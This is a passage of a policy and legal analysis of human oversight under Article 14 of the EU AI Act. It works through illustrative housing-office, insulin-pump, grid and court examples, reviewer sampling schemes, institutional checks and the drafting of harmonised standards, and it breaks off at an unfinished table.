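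The draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, names three categories of measure: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. These appear in the public contents list in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards institute DIN, along with clauses headed "Reaction timeframe", "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention" and "Overload and conflict". The headings show that the drafters treat time and workload as separate topics, but they do not show what the clauses require, and the draft may still change.

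| | AESIA's guide | Draft standard prEN 18229-3 (headings only) |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the categories | Whether a person acts before or after the system's action takes effect | When and how a person's attention turns to the system |
| Categories | In command, in the loop, on the loop | Retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention, continuous monitoring |
| Preference for high-risk uses | Usually in the loop | None visible |
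| Speed | Mentions immediacy, sets no times | Clauses on reaction timeframe and on infeasible real-time intervention |
| Workload | Notes that high volume often rules out approval of each action | Clause on overload and conflict |

None of the three headings mentions approval of every output. The list includes a clause on preventing unreviewed identification outputs, but only for remote biometric systems. The drafters may regard approval as a special case. Alternatively, "retrospective" may mean after the software has produced its output, which would include a reviewer checking a recommendation before the city acts on it. A provider cannot tell from the headings whether the draft and AESIA really disagree about the housing office.

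The draft's categories are easier to combine than AESIA's levels. For example, reviewers could check refusals, the software could alert them to conflicting income records, and a supervisor could monitor weekly refusal rates. AESIA's scale assigns one level to each system. It also lets the deployer choose the level, which is hard to reconcile with Article 14(3), because the provider must identify before the sale which measures the deployer will take. If the company's instructions require a person to approve each refusal, the city cannot move to on-the-loop control without breaching its duty to follow the instructions.

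StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an abstract of the draft, describes the draft as not specific to any sector. The draft is therefore unlikely to contain a reaction time for insulin pumps or a caseload for benefits offices, and the provider will have to work out such figures.

### Comparing reaction time with time to harm

A test of timing can help to choose among these forms of oversight. The overseer must detect that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and act. If these steps together take longer than the harm takes to occur, she cannot prevent it, whatever the interface looks like. Detection time includes any time a file or an alert spends waiting in a queue.

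The table applies the test to three systems. All the times are illustrative.

| | Housing aid: wrong refusal | Insulin pump: overdose, patient awake | Insulin pump: overdose, patient asleep | Grid component: wrong disconnection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 2 days in the queue | 5 minutes | 45 minutes | 10 seconds |
| Understand | 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 60 seconds |
| Decide | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 20 seconds |
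| Act | 1 minute | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Total | About 2 days | 27 minutes | 67 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Time to harm | 14 days, when the rent is due | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 0.2 seconds |
| Can the person prevent it? | Yes | Yes | No | No |

In the housing office, the city passes easily while the queue is short. But if reviewers spent 20 minutes on each of the 6,000 monthly files, the backlog would grow by 3,840 files a month. Within about eight days, a new file would wait longer than the 14 days the family has. The delay would affect the 4,100 applicants a month who qualify for aid, while the software wrongly refuses only 200 of them. Reviewing every file thoroughly would therefore do more harm than the errors it was meant to catch. This is a reason under Article 14(2), as well as a budgetary one, to choose which files to review thoroughly.

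Whether a doctor can stop a wrong insulin pump dose in time depends on the system's design. In AESIA's example, the system proposes the next dose, and the patient refills the pump and takes the dose only after a doctor has validated or adjusted it. AESIA chooses this level of oversight because applying the proposed dose immediately could endanger the patient's health.

Some pumps, however, adjust the insulin themselves every five minutes, or 288 times a day. A doctor who had to approve each adjustment for 50 patients would face 14,400 approvals a day. Instead, the doctor could set limits on the dose in advance and the patient could respond to alarms. According to the table, this works while the patient is awake. At night the alarm may not wake him in time, so the pump needs a function that suspends insulin by itself when blood sugar falls. People still need to oversee the pump, because a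 sensor may be wrong or the limits may no longer suit the patient.

The pump also shows why the stop function needs care. Suspending insulin protects a patient from an overdose, but a patient with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin for several hours can become seriously ill. The safe state is therefore temporary, and the pump has to alert someone that it has stopped.

The grid component detects faults on a power line and disconnects it. A wrong disconnection cuts off the customers on that line almost at once. The operator's two-minute response time is 600 times too long to prevent this, and neither training nor a better screen would make it short enough. The EDPS considers real-time oversight the stage that can be most consequential, because a person can still step in before the output takes effect, but here nobody could do so in time.

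The operator can still prevent some harms. She cannot stop the first wrong disconnection, but she can reconnect the line within minutes and limit how long people go without power. If the component disconnects the same line three times in an hour, she can switch to conventional protection before a fourth. The provider could also cap the load the component may disconnect, so that no single error affects a hospital or a whole district. In the draft standard's terms, the operator would rely on alerts and retrospective review, while the cap would protect people during the seconds when she cannot intervene.

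The grid operator can also be overloaded. If a storm sets off 40 alarms in ten minutes and each takes two minutes to handle, one operator would need 80 minutes for all of them. An alarm that she could handle if it came alone may then wait for over an hour. A provider should therefore apply the test to the busiest situation it can reasonably foresee, and the system should put the alarms with the shortest time to harm first.

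### Choosing 2,160 files out of 6,000

The housing office has limited working hours, so the city has to decide which files should get the 20 minutes. As before, 200 of the 2,000 recommended refusals and 100 of the 4,000 recommended grants are wrong, and 180 of these 300 errors are in the 600 files with irregular incomes. Assume also that half of those 600 files are recommended refusals, and that two thirds of the errors in them are wrongful refusals, the same share as in the other files.

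| Files that reviewers check | Number of files | Wrong recommendations among them | Wrongful refusals that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 2,160 | 108 | 128 |
| All irregular incomes, the rest at random | 2,160 | About 215 | About 57 |
| Only refusals with irregular incomes | 300 | 120 | 80 |
| All refusals, plus 160 random grants | 2,160 | 204 | 0 |

If the city wanted to find as many errors as possible, it would review the files with irregular incomes first and spend the remaining time on files chosen at random. Reviewers would then see about 215 errors, more than under any other option in the table. But about 72 of those errors are grants to families that do not qualify, while 57 families are wrongly refused without anyone looking at their files.

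The product-safety reading, under which oversight reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level, supports checking refusals, but not necessarily all of them. The 300 refusals with irregular incomes are wrong in 40% of cases and take only 100 hours to check. Of the other 1,700, 80 are wrong (4.7%), and a company that had accepted a 5% error rate for this hazard might leave them unchecked. That would be hard to defend while the reviewers still had 620 unused hours. It would be much easier to defend if the city had only two reviewers, but 80 families a month would still be wrongly refused.

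On the fundamental-rights reading, the city checks all 2,000 refusals so that each refused family has a real chance of correction. This takes 667 hours and leaves time for 160 other files. Here, one selection of files satisfies both readings. With fewer reviewers, the city would have to choose between them, and the fundamental-rights reading would require it to add staff or give the software a smaller role.

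The city should draw the 160 files at random from the grants. It can expect about four of them to be wrong. Ten wrong files in one month would be unlikely to happen by chance, and the city would have reason to ask whether an update had changed the software. Only about 27 files would come from the minority, so the city would have to combine several months of samples to compare error rates between ethnic groups.

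The choice of which files to review also depends on which of the three readings of "effectively" applies. On the capability reading, the company must make the selection possible, for example by letting reviewers sort files by recommendation and type of income, and the city may then choose as it likes. On the result reading, the city should test different selections on past files and use the one that leaves the fewest wrongful refusals. On the conditions reading, a file counts as overseen only if the reviewer had enough time for it, so if reviewers properly checked 2,160 files, the city could not claim that they had checked 6,000.

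For the 3,840 grants that nobody looks at, the city would still need a national law that allows automated grants, as data protection law requires.

The city could also let the software choose the files to review. Suppose it flagged 2,160 applications as doubtful and these included 240 of the 300 errors. That would find more errors than any selection in the table, but the software would not flag the other 60, and some of those would be wrongful refusals. Alerts are therefore better used to decide which refusals to read first, and for how long, than to decide which ones nobody reads.

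Griesel and Matschak note that the Act does not specify how many qualified people a deployer needs. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* mentions that a checklist could include maximum durations for oversight tasks, but does not propose any. The software company can fill this gap in its instructions. If its trials show that properly checking a file takes 20 minutes, it can state that a reviewer with 120 working hours a month should handle no more than 360 files in that time, and that the software is not suitable for an office that plans to give a reviewer 1,000.

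## Choosing between individual control and institutional checks

A cap on the number of files per reviewer would give each reviewer time to read, but she would still see only her own files. If the software fails one group of applicants more often than another, or if the reviewers as a team add errors, she could not tell from any single file. On one reading of Article 14, a capable person with the power to intervene is enough despite this limit. On the other, the organisation must also check that person, because she is fallible too.

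### Control by an individual operator

The wording of Article 14(4) favours individual control over institutional checks. The text, as the European Commission reproduces it, lists five things that "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned" must be able to do, and one person could do all of them. Point (d) applies "in any particular situation", which suggests a decision about a single case. For biometric matches, where the legislators wanted extra protection, they added a second person rather than an audit.

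Practical reasons also support this reading. A nurse at the bedside can stop a faulty infusion pump within seconds, whereas an auditor would find the overdose weeks later. A named person with authority also gives a court or a refused applicant somebody to question. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* criticises organisations for assuming that an organisational chart satisfies Article 26(2). A chart does not show that the person in a post knows the job.

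However, the Act refers to natural *persons* throughout, and Article 26(2) does not specify whether each of them needs every ability. If each did, all six housing reviewers would need the power to halt the software for the whole city, which a city is unlikely to grant. More plausibly, the deployer may divide the abilities, provided that each person has those needed for the decisions they face. A reviewer must be able to reverse a refusal, but her head of department can hold the power to switch the system off. If the city may divide oversight in this way, it can also assign some of it to people who never handle a live application.

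The individual reading also assumes that the person stays competent. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) objects that a regulation can guarantee that a person is able to intervene, but not that they can still tell when to, an ability that reliance on AI may wear away. In the housing office, a reviewer hired after the software arrived may never have decided an application without a recommendation. The EDPS adds that both deployers and the people affected may wrongly assume that human operators will catch every anomaly, which encourages over-reliance on the system.

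### Two degrees of oversight and two ways to fail

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, starts from the same doubt about overseers but proposes building that doubt into the organisation. He wrote about the draft Act, so his references to particular provisions need checking against the final text, but most of his argument does not depend on them.

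He first separates two roles. A first-degree overseer has "counterfactual influence", meaning that the initial decision could have turned out differently because of her. A second-degree overseer can only correct a decision afterwards, for example by hearing an appeal or checking the system's logs. At Meta, the moderators who judge flagged posts are first-degree overseers. The company's Oversight Board is a second-degree overseer. In 2022 it restored a cartoon about the Colombian police that Meta's partly automated system had removed.

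The six housing reviewers are first-degree overseers, because a recommendation takes effect only through them. An official who hears appeals or samples closed files is a second-degree overseer. Laux leaves open whether developers, who also shape outputs, count as first-degree overseers. If the software company lowered the system's threshold for recommending refusal from 0.80 to 0.70, it would influence far more decisions than any reviewer, but this would not ordinarily be called overseeing a case.

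His next step is to ask why overseers fail, and he gives two general reasons. They may lack competence, partly because organisations tend to introduce AI where it outperforms people, who must then judge something better than themselves. They may also have bad incentives, such as a quota, boredom, or an auditor's wish for repeat business. Crossing the two roles with the two reasons produces four areas of concern, which Laux labels A to D:

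| | Lack of competence | Bad incentives |
|---|---|---|
| First-degree overseer (housing reviewer) | A: she cannot tell that the software has misread a foreign income | C: she approves refusals quickly because her manager counts closed files |
| Second-degree overseer (auditor) | B: he finds single mistakes but cannot work out whether error rates differ between groups | D: he plays down problems because the software company may hire him again |

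A remedy for one area in the table may do nothing for another. Training the reviewer helps with A, but if her manager still judges her by how many files she closes, she will not have time to look for the errors she has learned to recognise.

### Six principles from democratic theory

Laux takes his remedy from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who observed that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. Voters can remove governments, courts can overrule them, and citizens can therefore risk trusting them. Sztompka listed twelve such principles. Laux condenses them to six for AI oversight, primarily in the public sector, and calls the result institutionalised distrust:

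- Justification: whoever exercises power must show that they are fit to. The city would test whether its reviewers improve on the software and whether its auditors can detect a difference between groups. Laux thinks it would go too far to read compulsory testing into the draft Act, but he considers such tests useful for meeting the principle.
- Periodical mandates: as with terms of office, outside auditors rotate so that the companies they check cannot capture them. The city might change its auditor every three years.
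- Collective decisions: as on a jury, several people decide, so that one person's bad motives or mistakes matter less.
- Limited competence of institutions: here "competence" means legal power. The city's auditors could order it to reopen files, but could not decide applications themselves. Laux also wants several second-degree bodies with comparable technical skill, so that they can check each other.
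- Justiciability and accountability: people whom a decision affects can appeal, complain or sue. The final Act goes further here than the proposal did. It lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority (Article 85) and adds the right to an explanation. The proposed AI liability directive, from which Laux also hoped for help, has since failed, because the Commission withdrew it.
- Transparency: the organisation discloses how oversight itself works, including whether the human involvement is real, whether overseers use AI, and how well they perform. The city would publish its test results in language that applicants can follow.

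Laux expects the principles to work better against bad incentives than against lack of competence. Some of the principles also conflict. An auditor who must leave after three years takes his knowledge of the software with him. Groups can amplify their members' errors as well as cancel them out.

He also doubts that the two-person rule for biometric matches makes decisions more accurate, because two people are too few to gain from pooling their judgement. If that were the aim, he would add a third. The housing figures show why. Suppose each reviewer corrects 60% of wrong recommendations and wrongly overturns 4% of right ones, as in the earlier example, and that colleagues who review the same file make their mistakes independently:

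| Who decides each file | Wrong recommendations corrected | Right recommendations overturned | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 180 | 228 | 348 |
| Two, and either may override | 252 | 447 | 495 |
| Two, and both must agree to override | 108 | 9 | 201 |
| Three, by majority | 194 | 27 | 132 |

(The last column uses unrounded figures.) Adding a third reviewer lets the city reduce both kinds of error, whereas with two it can reduce one only by increasing the other. But reviewers who share training and look at the same recommendation will often make the same mistake, so the real gain would be smaller. Having three reviewers spend 20 minutes each on all 2,000 refusals would take 2,000 hours, and the city has 720. It could instead use panels only for the 300 refusals with irregular incomes, which would take 300 hours and leave almost 15 minutes for each of the other 1,700.

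### Justification and public approval before use

The idea that oversight is a problem of institutional design comes from Ben Green of the University of Michigan, whose work Laux builds on. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies and finds that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. Because the policies assume that people can, they also create a false sense of security that helps governments adopt algorithms they would otherwise have to defend. Green has also remarked that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (quoted in Hindi 2025, *Green*).

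One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about a secret commercial formula that predicted whether a defendant would reoffend. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult the score at sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence, and required a written warning about its limits. The court thus accepted the tool because judges kept their discretion, without evidence that they could recognise a bad score. Green argues that when such a tool fails, blame also shifts from the vendor and the agency that chose it to the person who used it.

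He would replace this trust in individuals with two stages of institutional oversight. First, the agency must justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. Second, the public must be able to review the justification, and a democratic process must approve it before the agency adopts the algorithm. The agency should then keep monitoring how its staff use and override the algorithm.

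The housing team that added 48 errors a month would fail at the first stage, because a trial on past files would reveal the problem before any family received a letter. The same people might pass if their work were arranged differently. Green's procedure is therefore more persuasive than his general claim about human ability, which fits poorly with, for example, the results at the Danish job portal Jobindex.

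Laux broadly supports the demand for evidence but warns against an illusion of certainty. Everyone agrees that fewer deaths are better, but anyone reporting on fairness must first decide what a fair result is. The housing office's rules determine who qualifies for aid, but not how large a gap between ethnic groups is tolerable. This is a reason to debate the limit in public, as Green proposes, rather than let the provider's engineers set it.

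### How far the Act supports institutional checks

The Act has no equivalent of Green's second stage. The city must notify the market surveillance authority of its assessment under Article 27, but it does not need the authority's approval or a public vote. Public bodies must also register their use of most Annex III systems in an EU database, with a summary of the assessment, so residents could at least find out about it.

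Enqvist (2023), in *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act*, asks what must be overseen, when, and by whom. These questions are a useful guide to the checks that follow adoption. She examined the Commission's proposal and warned against relying too heavily on providers to secure oversight of their own systems. The Act's final text covers her questions a little more fully.

Article 14(1) concerns oversight of the system, not of each output separately, and a pattern across 6,000 files is as much a part of the system's behavior as any one recommendation.

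Article 14 concerns oversight of AI systems "during the period in which they are in use". The European Parliament wanted to add that a thorough investigation must be possible after an incident, so Laux, writing before the negotiations ended, left open whether the article covers second-degree oversight. The final text omits Parliament's addition, but the city uses the software continuously, so someone who checks last month's files is still overseeing a system in use. Article 14(4)(d) also lets overseers "reverse" an output, which they can do only after the system has produced it.

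The proposal did not expressly oblige deployers to assign anyone to oversight. Article 26(2) now does, which partly addresses Enqvist's warning. But Article 26(3) still refers to the measures "indicated by the provider". If the software company indicates only an override button, the city can argue that it has no further duty.

Four provisions give the institutional reading some support:

| Provision | Support for checks by the organisation | Limit |
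|---|---|---|
| Article 14(3)(b) | The provider may identify measures for the deployer to carry out, and sampling closed files could be one | The provider chooses the measures |
| Article 17 | The provider's quality management must include testing, monitoring after sale, and a framework that makes management and staff accountable | Binds the company, not the city |
| Article 26 | The deployer must take organisational measures, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months | Does not mention checking the overseers |
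| Article 27 | The assessment must describe human oversight, and internal governance and complaint arrangements in case harm occurs | Exempts most private deployers |

None of these provisions explicitly requires a second-degree check, but a duty can still follow from Article 14(3), which requires measures commensurate with the risks. If the company's own tests show that the software makes more errors in the minority's files, instructions that rely only on individual reviewers would leave a known risk to fundamental rights without any measure that could detect it. The company would have to identify such a measure, and once it was in the instructions, Article 26(1) would oblige the city to carry it out. The argument is much weaker for a system with no such pattern of errors.

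Even under the institutional reading, the city still needs its reviewers. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people, and without reviewers the city's decisions would count as solely automated under data protection law.

### A monthly sample for the housing office

As a second-degree check, the city could have a data officer draw 100 files at random each month from the 1,000 minority applications and 100 from the other 5,000. Two experienced caseworkers, who are not among the six reviewers and do not report to the head of housing, would decide these cases again without knowing the recommendation, the outcome or which group the applicant belongs to. The city may use data on ethnic origin for this purpose only under the strict conditions of Article 4a.

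On average, the sample would contain 15 wrong recommendations from the minority and 3 from the other applicants. A plain sample of 200 files would contain only about 33 from the minority, with five wrong recommendations in each group. Equal samples overstate the overall error rate, since 18 errors in 200 files is 9% and the true rate is 5%. The city therefore has to weight each group by its real size before it reports an overall figure.

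The sample also tests the reviewers. If they correct 60% of wrong recommendations and overturn 4% of right ones in both groups, the caseworkers would find roughly this:

| In 100 sampled files | Minority | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 15 | 3 |
| Corrected by reviewers | 9 | 2 |
| Right recommendations that reviewers overturned | 3 | 4 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 9 | 5 |

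The city would learn that the software treats the groups differently and that its reviewers narrow the gap, partly by making things worse for everyone else.

A reviewer would know none of this, because she has no reason to compare error rates between groups and cannot count the errors she misses. Her wrong overrides are even harder for her to detect, because each one looks to her like an error she caught. In the example, each reviewer overrides 68 recommendations a month, 38 of them wrongly.

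Samples vary by chance, so the city should decide in advance which result calls for action. Suppose it acts when the minority sample contains at least eight more wrong recommendations than the other. If both groups had a true error rate of 5%, a difference that large would occur in about one month in a hundred. If the true rates were 15% for the minority and 3% for the other group, it would occur in nearly nine months out of ten. When the difference reaches eight, the city would inform the company, reopen recent refusals in the affected group, and if necessary stop showing recommendations for those files. One month of samples cannot establish that the minority's error rate is exactly five times as high, but six months would give a reasonable estimate.

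The caseworkers make mistakes too. If they wrongly found fault with 3% of correct recommendations, the apparent errors among the other applicants would double from three to six. A second caseworker should therefore make a new decision on every file in which the first disagrees with the software or the reviewer, about 25 files a month.

This check corrects few errors directly, because it covers only 200 of the 6,000 files. It also comes late for a family whose rent is due within 14 days, though sampling 50 files a week would shorten the delay. Only the reviewers can stop a wrong refusal before the letter goes out.

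### Cost, blame and the words of the Act

The sample would take about 75 hours a month, including the second decisions, which is more than half of one reviewer's working time. If the city took those hours from the present team, reviewers would check 225 fewer files a month, at 20 minutes each. Until the city knows whether its reviewers help, the money is better spent on the sample than on a seventh reviewer.

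For a small deployer the objection is stronger. A company that uses AI to fill ten posts a year cannot sample 100 applicants from each group. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* acknowledges that empirical evaluations of oversight need far more resources than checklists. The provider is better placed because it has to monitor its product after sale and could combine results from many small customers. Those results would show how the software performs for different groups, but not whether a particular manager overrides it sensibly.

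A more serious objection is that institutional checks dilute responsibility. When six reviewers, two caseworkers and a head of department all have a part in oversight, each may count on the others to catch mistakes. Reviewers who know that somebody samples their files might read them less carefully. The city can limit this by making each reviewer responsible for their own files, the caseworkers for the sample, and the head of department for deciding whether to suspend the software.

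Individual control concentrates blame on the person with the least influence over the system. After the fatal crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber. In the housing office, a reviewer with 1,000 files a month could similarly be blamed for the effects of a quota she did not set. The sample would shift attention to the software and the workload. At about 33 files per reviewer, the sample is too small to rank her against her colleagues, and the city should not use it for that.

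If the city instead bought an AI tool to monitor and score the reviewers' performance, that tool would itself be high-risk under the employment heading of Annex III. Article 2(11) also allows national laws and collective agreements that protect workers better when employers use AI (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

The caseworkers are natural persons, so the city can assign oversight to them under Article 26(2) if they have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This answers the textual objection that the Act assigns oversight to persons and not to institutions. The text does exclude a committee that receives a quarterly report and can do nothing about a file. In Principle makes a related point when it assumes that the "human in command" model does not lead to supervision of the specific process. The caseworkers avoid this problem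 because they decide real files and can have them reopened.

### Judges as overseers

Individual control is most likely to work when a judge oversees the AI system they use. A judge has legal training, the authority to disregard any recommendation, a duty to give reasons, and protection from managers who might discourage overrides. Annex III classifies AI as high-risk if it helps a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a case.

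Two recent articles reach the opposite conclusion. In *Judges-in-the-loop?*, Banks (2026) assesses the professional responsibilities, skills, motivations and biases of judges who review each output and decide whether to follow it. Banks finds oversight "too big for judges-in-the-loop alone" and proposes another way of involving them. *From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight* (2026) argues for dedicated oversight bodies that combine human design with human review, partly because judges may not fully control the systems they work with.

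Even an able judge cannot detect some software defects from her own cases alone. Suppose that 30 judges decide 3,000 eviction cases a year with software that summarises the evidence. In 60 of the cases the documents are translations, and in 12 of those the summary is seriously wrong. Each judge would hear an average of two cases with translated documents a year, and about two thirds of the judges would see no wrong summary that year. Across the whole court, 12 of the 60 summaries would be wrong, which is a serious defect in the software.

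Courts already practise much institutionalised distrust, including panels, published reasons and appeals. But an appeal court examines the judgment, not the software, and only in cases that somebody appeals. A tenant who does not know that the software's summary was wrong has no reason to appeal on that ground.

The public may also find a judge's presence reassuring whether or not she catches errors. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* that people regard decisions by machines as less fair than decisions by human judges. In two experiments with 7,651 participants, they tested a procedure in which a human consults an algorithm's recommendation but keeps the final say, and it closed at least part of the gap. This reassurance is a benefit if the judge improves the decisions, but otherwise it is the false sense of security that Green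 describes.

An oversight body for courts could threaten judicial independence. If it recorded how often each judge departed from the software's output, it could put pressure on judges to conform, even if nobody intended it. Laux's principle of limited powers suggests how to restrict such a body. Judges and statisticians could together sample closed cases, publish the software's error rates and withdraw it from use, but they would keep no figures on individual judges and could not alter a judgment.

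Such a body would therefore have less power than the city's caseworkers, who can have a wrong refusal reopened. If the body found the 12 faulty summaries a year later, the time limit for an appeal might have passed, and the tenants could then get a new decision only if national law allowed the court to reopen their cases.

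## Showing that oversight complies

The software company must decide whether its oversight measures satisfy Article 14 before the city buys the system, usually without an outside check. For housing aid, as for most uses on the Annex III list, Article 43 prescribes internal control, in which the provider assesses its own system. The company checks its quality management and technical documentation against the Act, signs an EU declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking and registers the system in an EU database.

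### Who checks, and on what evidence

An outside assessor, known as a notified body, takes part in two main cases. For a product such as an insulin pump, the body that already examines the medical device also examines whether people can oversee its AI. For biometric systems, the provider may choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Neither exists yet for human oversight, so a company selling remote biometric identification would have to go to a notified body.

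Product law sometimes lets a manufacturer that follows harmonised standards skip assessment by a notified body. According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), a product that takes this route remains high-risk under the Commission's draft. Article 14 would still apply.

The main evidence is the technical documentation, which the provider must keep for ten years. Annex IV requires it to include an assessment of the oversight measures that Article 14 calls for, but does not specify how thorough this assessment must be. The housing company could describe its override button in one page or report a trial with 50 caseworkers. A notified body that is not satisfied with the provider's tests must carry out its own, but nobody has that task under internal control.

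The city does not go through a conformity assessment. Its evidence is what it produces as it works, such as training records, rosters, the Article 27 assessment and the system's logs. An inspector will see most of this only if somebody complains or the authority picks the city for a check.

After the sale, market surveillance authorities can demand the provider's documentation and the logs under its control. If the documents do not show whether a system has infringed fundamental rights, a body that protects those rights can ask the authority to organise a technical test. An authority that finds a breach must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. That is too little time to design and test a new interface, so the housing software would probably first stop showing recommendations for the affected files.

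Fines for breaching the provider's or deployer's duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower figure, so a software company with a turnover of €40 million would face at most €1.2 million. Fines for giving an authority misleading information can reach €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, and the same rule decides which figure applies. Each Member State decides how far its public bodies can be fined, so the city may face no fine for a staffing plan for which a private landlord could be fined.

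### What a harmonised standard would change

The European Commission explains that when a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity, the authorities have to disprove conformity. Without such a standard, the company has to persuade an inspector with its own documentation.

The Commission has so far cited one standard under the Act, EN 18286:2026 on quality management. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) dates the announcement to 19 October 2026. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that providers who implement the standard gain a presumption of conformity with Article 17. The presumption does not extend to Article 14, so the housing company could have faultless procedures for testing and complaints and still have to prove from scratch that caseworkers can oversee its software.

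The oversight standard, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. It comes from JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. In December 2025 AESIA listed human oversight as part of a standard that also covered logging and transparency, but oversight now has a separate document. DIN published the draft in Germany on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. This public enquiry stage also includes a vote by the national standards bodies. No result appears to be public yet.

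If the vote is positive, CEN and CENELEC may skip the usual second vote and publish directly, under measures they adopted in October 2025 for key AI standards. Comments from the enquiry are then held over until the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If they do so here, a national body that asked in September for a maximum caseload per reviewer might have its request considered only after providers had begun relying on the first version. In the same package, CEN and CENELEC asked for small drafting groups of experts who were already active, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025).

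The quality-management standard offers a rough guide to timing. Its enquiry ran for 12 weeks and closed on 22 January 2026, according to adamleonsmith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, and the Commission cited the standard about nine months later. At that pace, the Commission would cite the oversight standard around July 2027. Article 14 applies to the housing software five months after that, so a company that waits for the standard before designing its screens would have little time left.

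The DIN contents list includes a clause headed "Testing for automation bias". It starts on the same page as four other headings, so it is probably only a few paragraphs long. A clause that short could require a test but could hardly set out a protocol with sample sizes and a pass mark. It is also unclear from the heading whether the company must test its own trial users before the sale or give the city a way to test its reviewers. The British Standards Institution says the standard is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so the first is more likely.

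The European Commission's criteria for citing a standard will also limit what this one can contain. According to the Commission's February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, these include reproducible tests and requirements that concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of an economic operator. The number of minutes the city gives each reviewer is not a property of the software. A standard could still oblige the company to test how long a proper check takes and print the result in the instructions, which the city must then follow. A test of human attention is also harder to reproduce than a test of a brake, because another six reviewers will perform differently.

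Even a cited standard will cover only the requirements listed in its Annex ZA, which maps the standard's clauses to the Act. Oversight also depends on risk management, for which JTC 21 is preparing a separate standard, prEN 18228. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) includes a table of the standards that providers may use for each requirement.

An international standard on the same subject, ISO/IEC 42105, is also being drafted. DIN's *Information technology* (2025) gives 16 February 2026 as the deadline for comments. The standard is titled as "guidance for human oversight of AI systems", and following it would not by itself create a presumption of conformity with the Act. European standards can adopt international ones, but the Commission refused to accept another of them, ISO/IEC 42001, for quality management because it used "risk" in a different sense and had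 a different overall objective. The housing company can use ISO/IEC 42105 for ideas, but an inspector need not accept it as proof of compliance.

### Private bodies and questions of rights

The oversight standard may settle questions that the legislators left open. For example, one clause of the draft concerns limits on residual risk where the provider leaves oversight measures to the deployer. In the housing office, such a limit could help determine how many wrongful refusals the company may leave for the reviewers to find. Critics object that private organisations should not decide such questions behind closed doors.

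Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, took this objection to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions. It complained that a few large companies dominate the work and that the public can see neither the experts' affiliations nor the minutes. It wants rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that has taken part in the committees since March 2026, reports in *The quiet rooms where the rules of AI are being written* (2026) that company representatives fill most of the seats and that civil society is "barely there".

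The Commission replied that it controls the start and end of the process, since it issues the request for a standard and reviews the result before citing it. Member States or the European Parliament can object afterwards. Seven Commission officials follow the committee as observers. The Commission regards industry's role as reasonable because the work needs technical knowledge and companies are the main users of standards. It also cited a 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts.

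That survey is weak evidence against the complaint because it combines four groups, and an "independent" expert may be a consultant with corporate clients. This is why the complainant wants consultants to name their clients. The Commission also acknowledges that it has no official statistics on the matter.

The Commission's power to refuse citation is a stronger answer, but it works better against a standard that ignores part of Article 14 than against one that covers the article and sets a lenient limit. The Commission holds that it may not interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the legal objectives. Whether reviewers may miss 40% of wrongful refusals is both a technical question and a question of rights. A family that disagreed with the limit could not lodge a formal objection to the standard, but it could complain to an authority, which would then have to overcome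 the presumption.

In its 2024 *Public.Resource.Org* judgment, the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission defends the secrecy of drafts, agendas and minutes by arguing that they are not yet law and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. This secrecy is a problem because people outside the committees can influence a standard only while it is a draft.

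In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho observed that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also covers documents from the drafting stage, and she did not accept that the matter was closed. On 27 November she asked the Commission to be more transparent about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). By then the enquiry on the oversight draft had closed in Germany.

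### From checklists to experiments

Until a standard is cited, the company must choose how to show that people can oversee its software. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, by two researchers and a specialist at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, describes options ranging from simple checklists to empirical tests of oversight. The table applies them to the housing office. The hours are illustrative and assume the present 7.2 minutes per file.

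| Way of proof | What happens | Cost in the housing office | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
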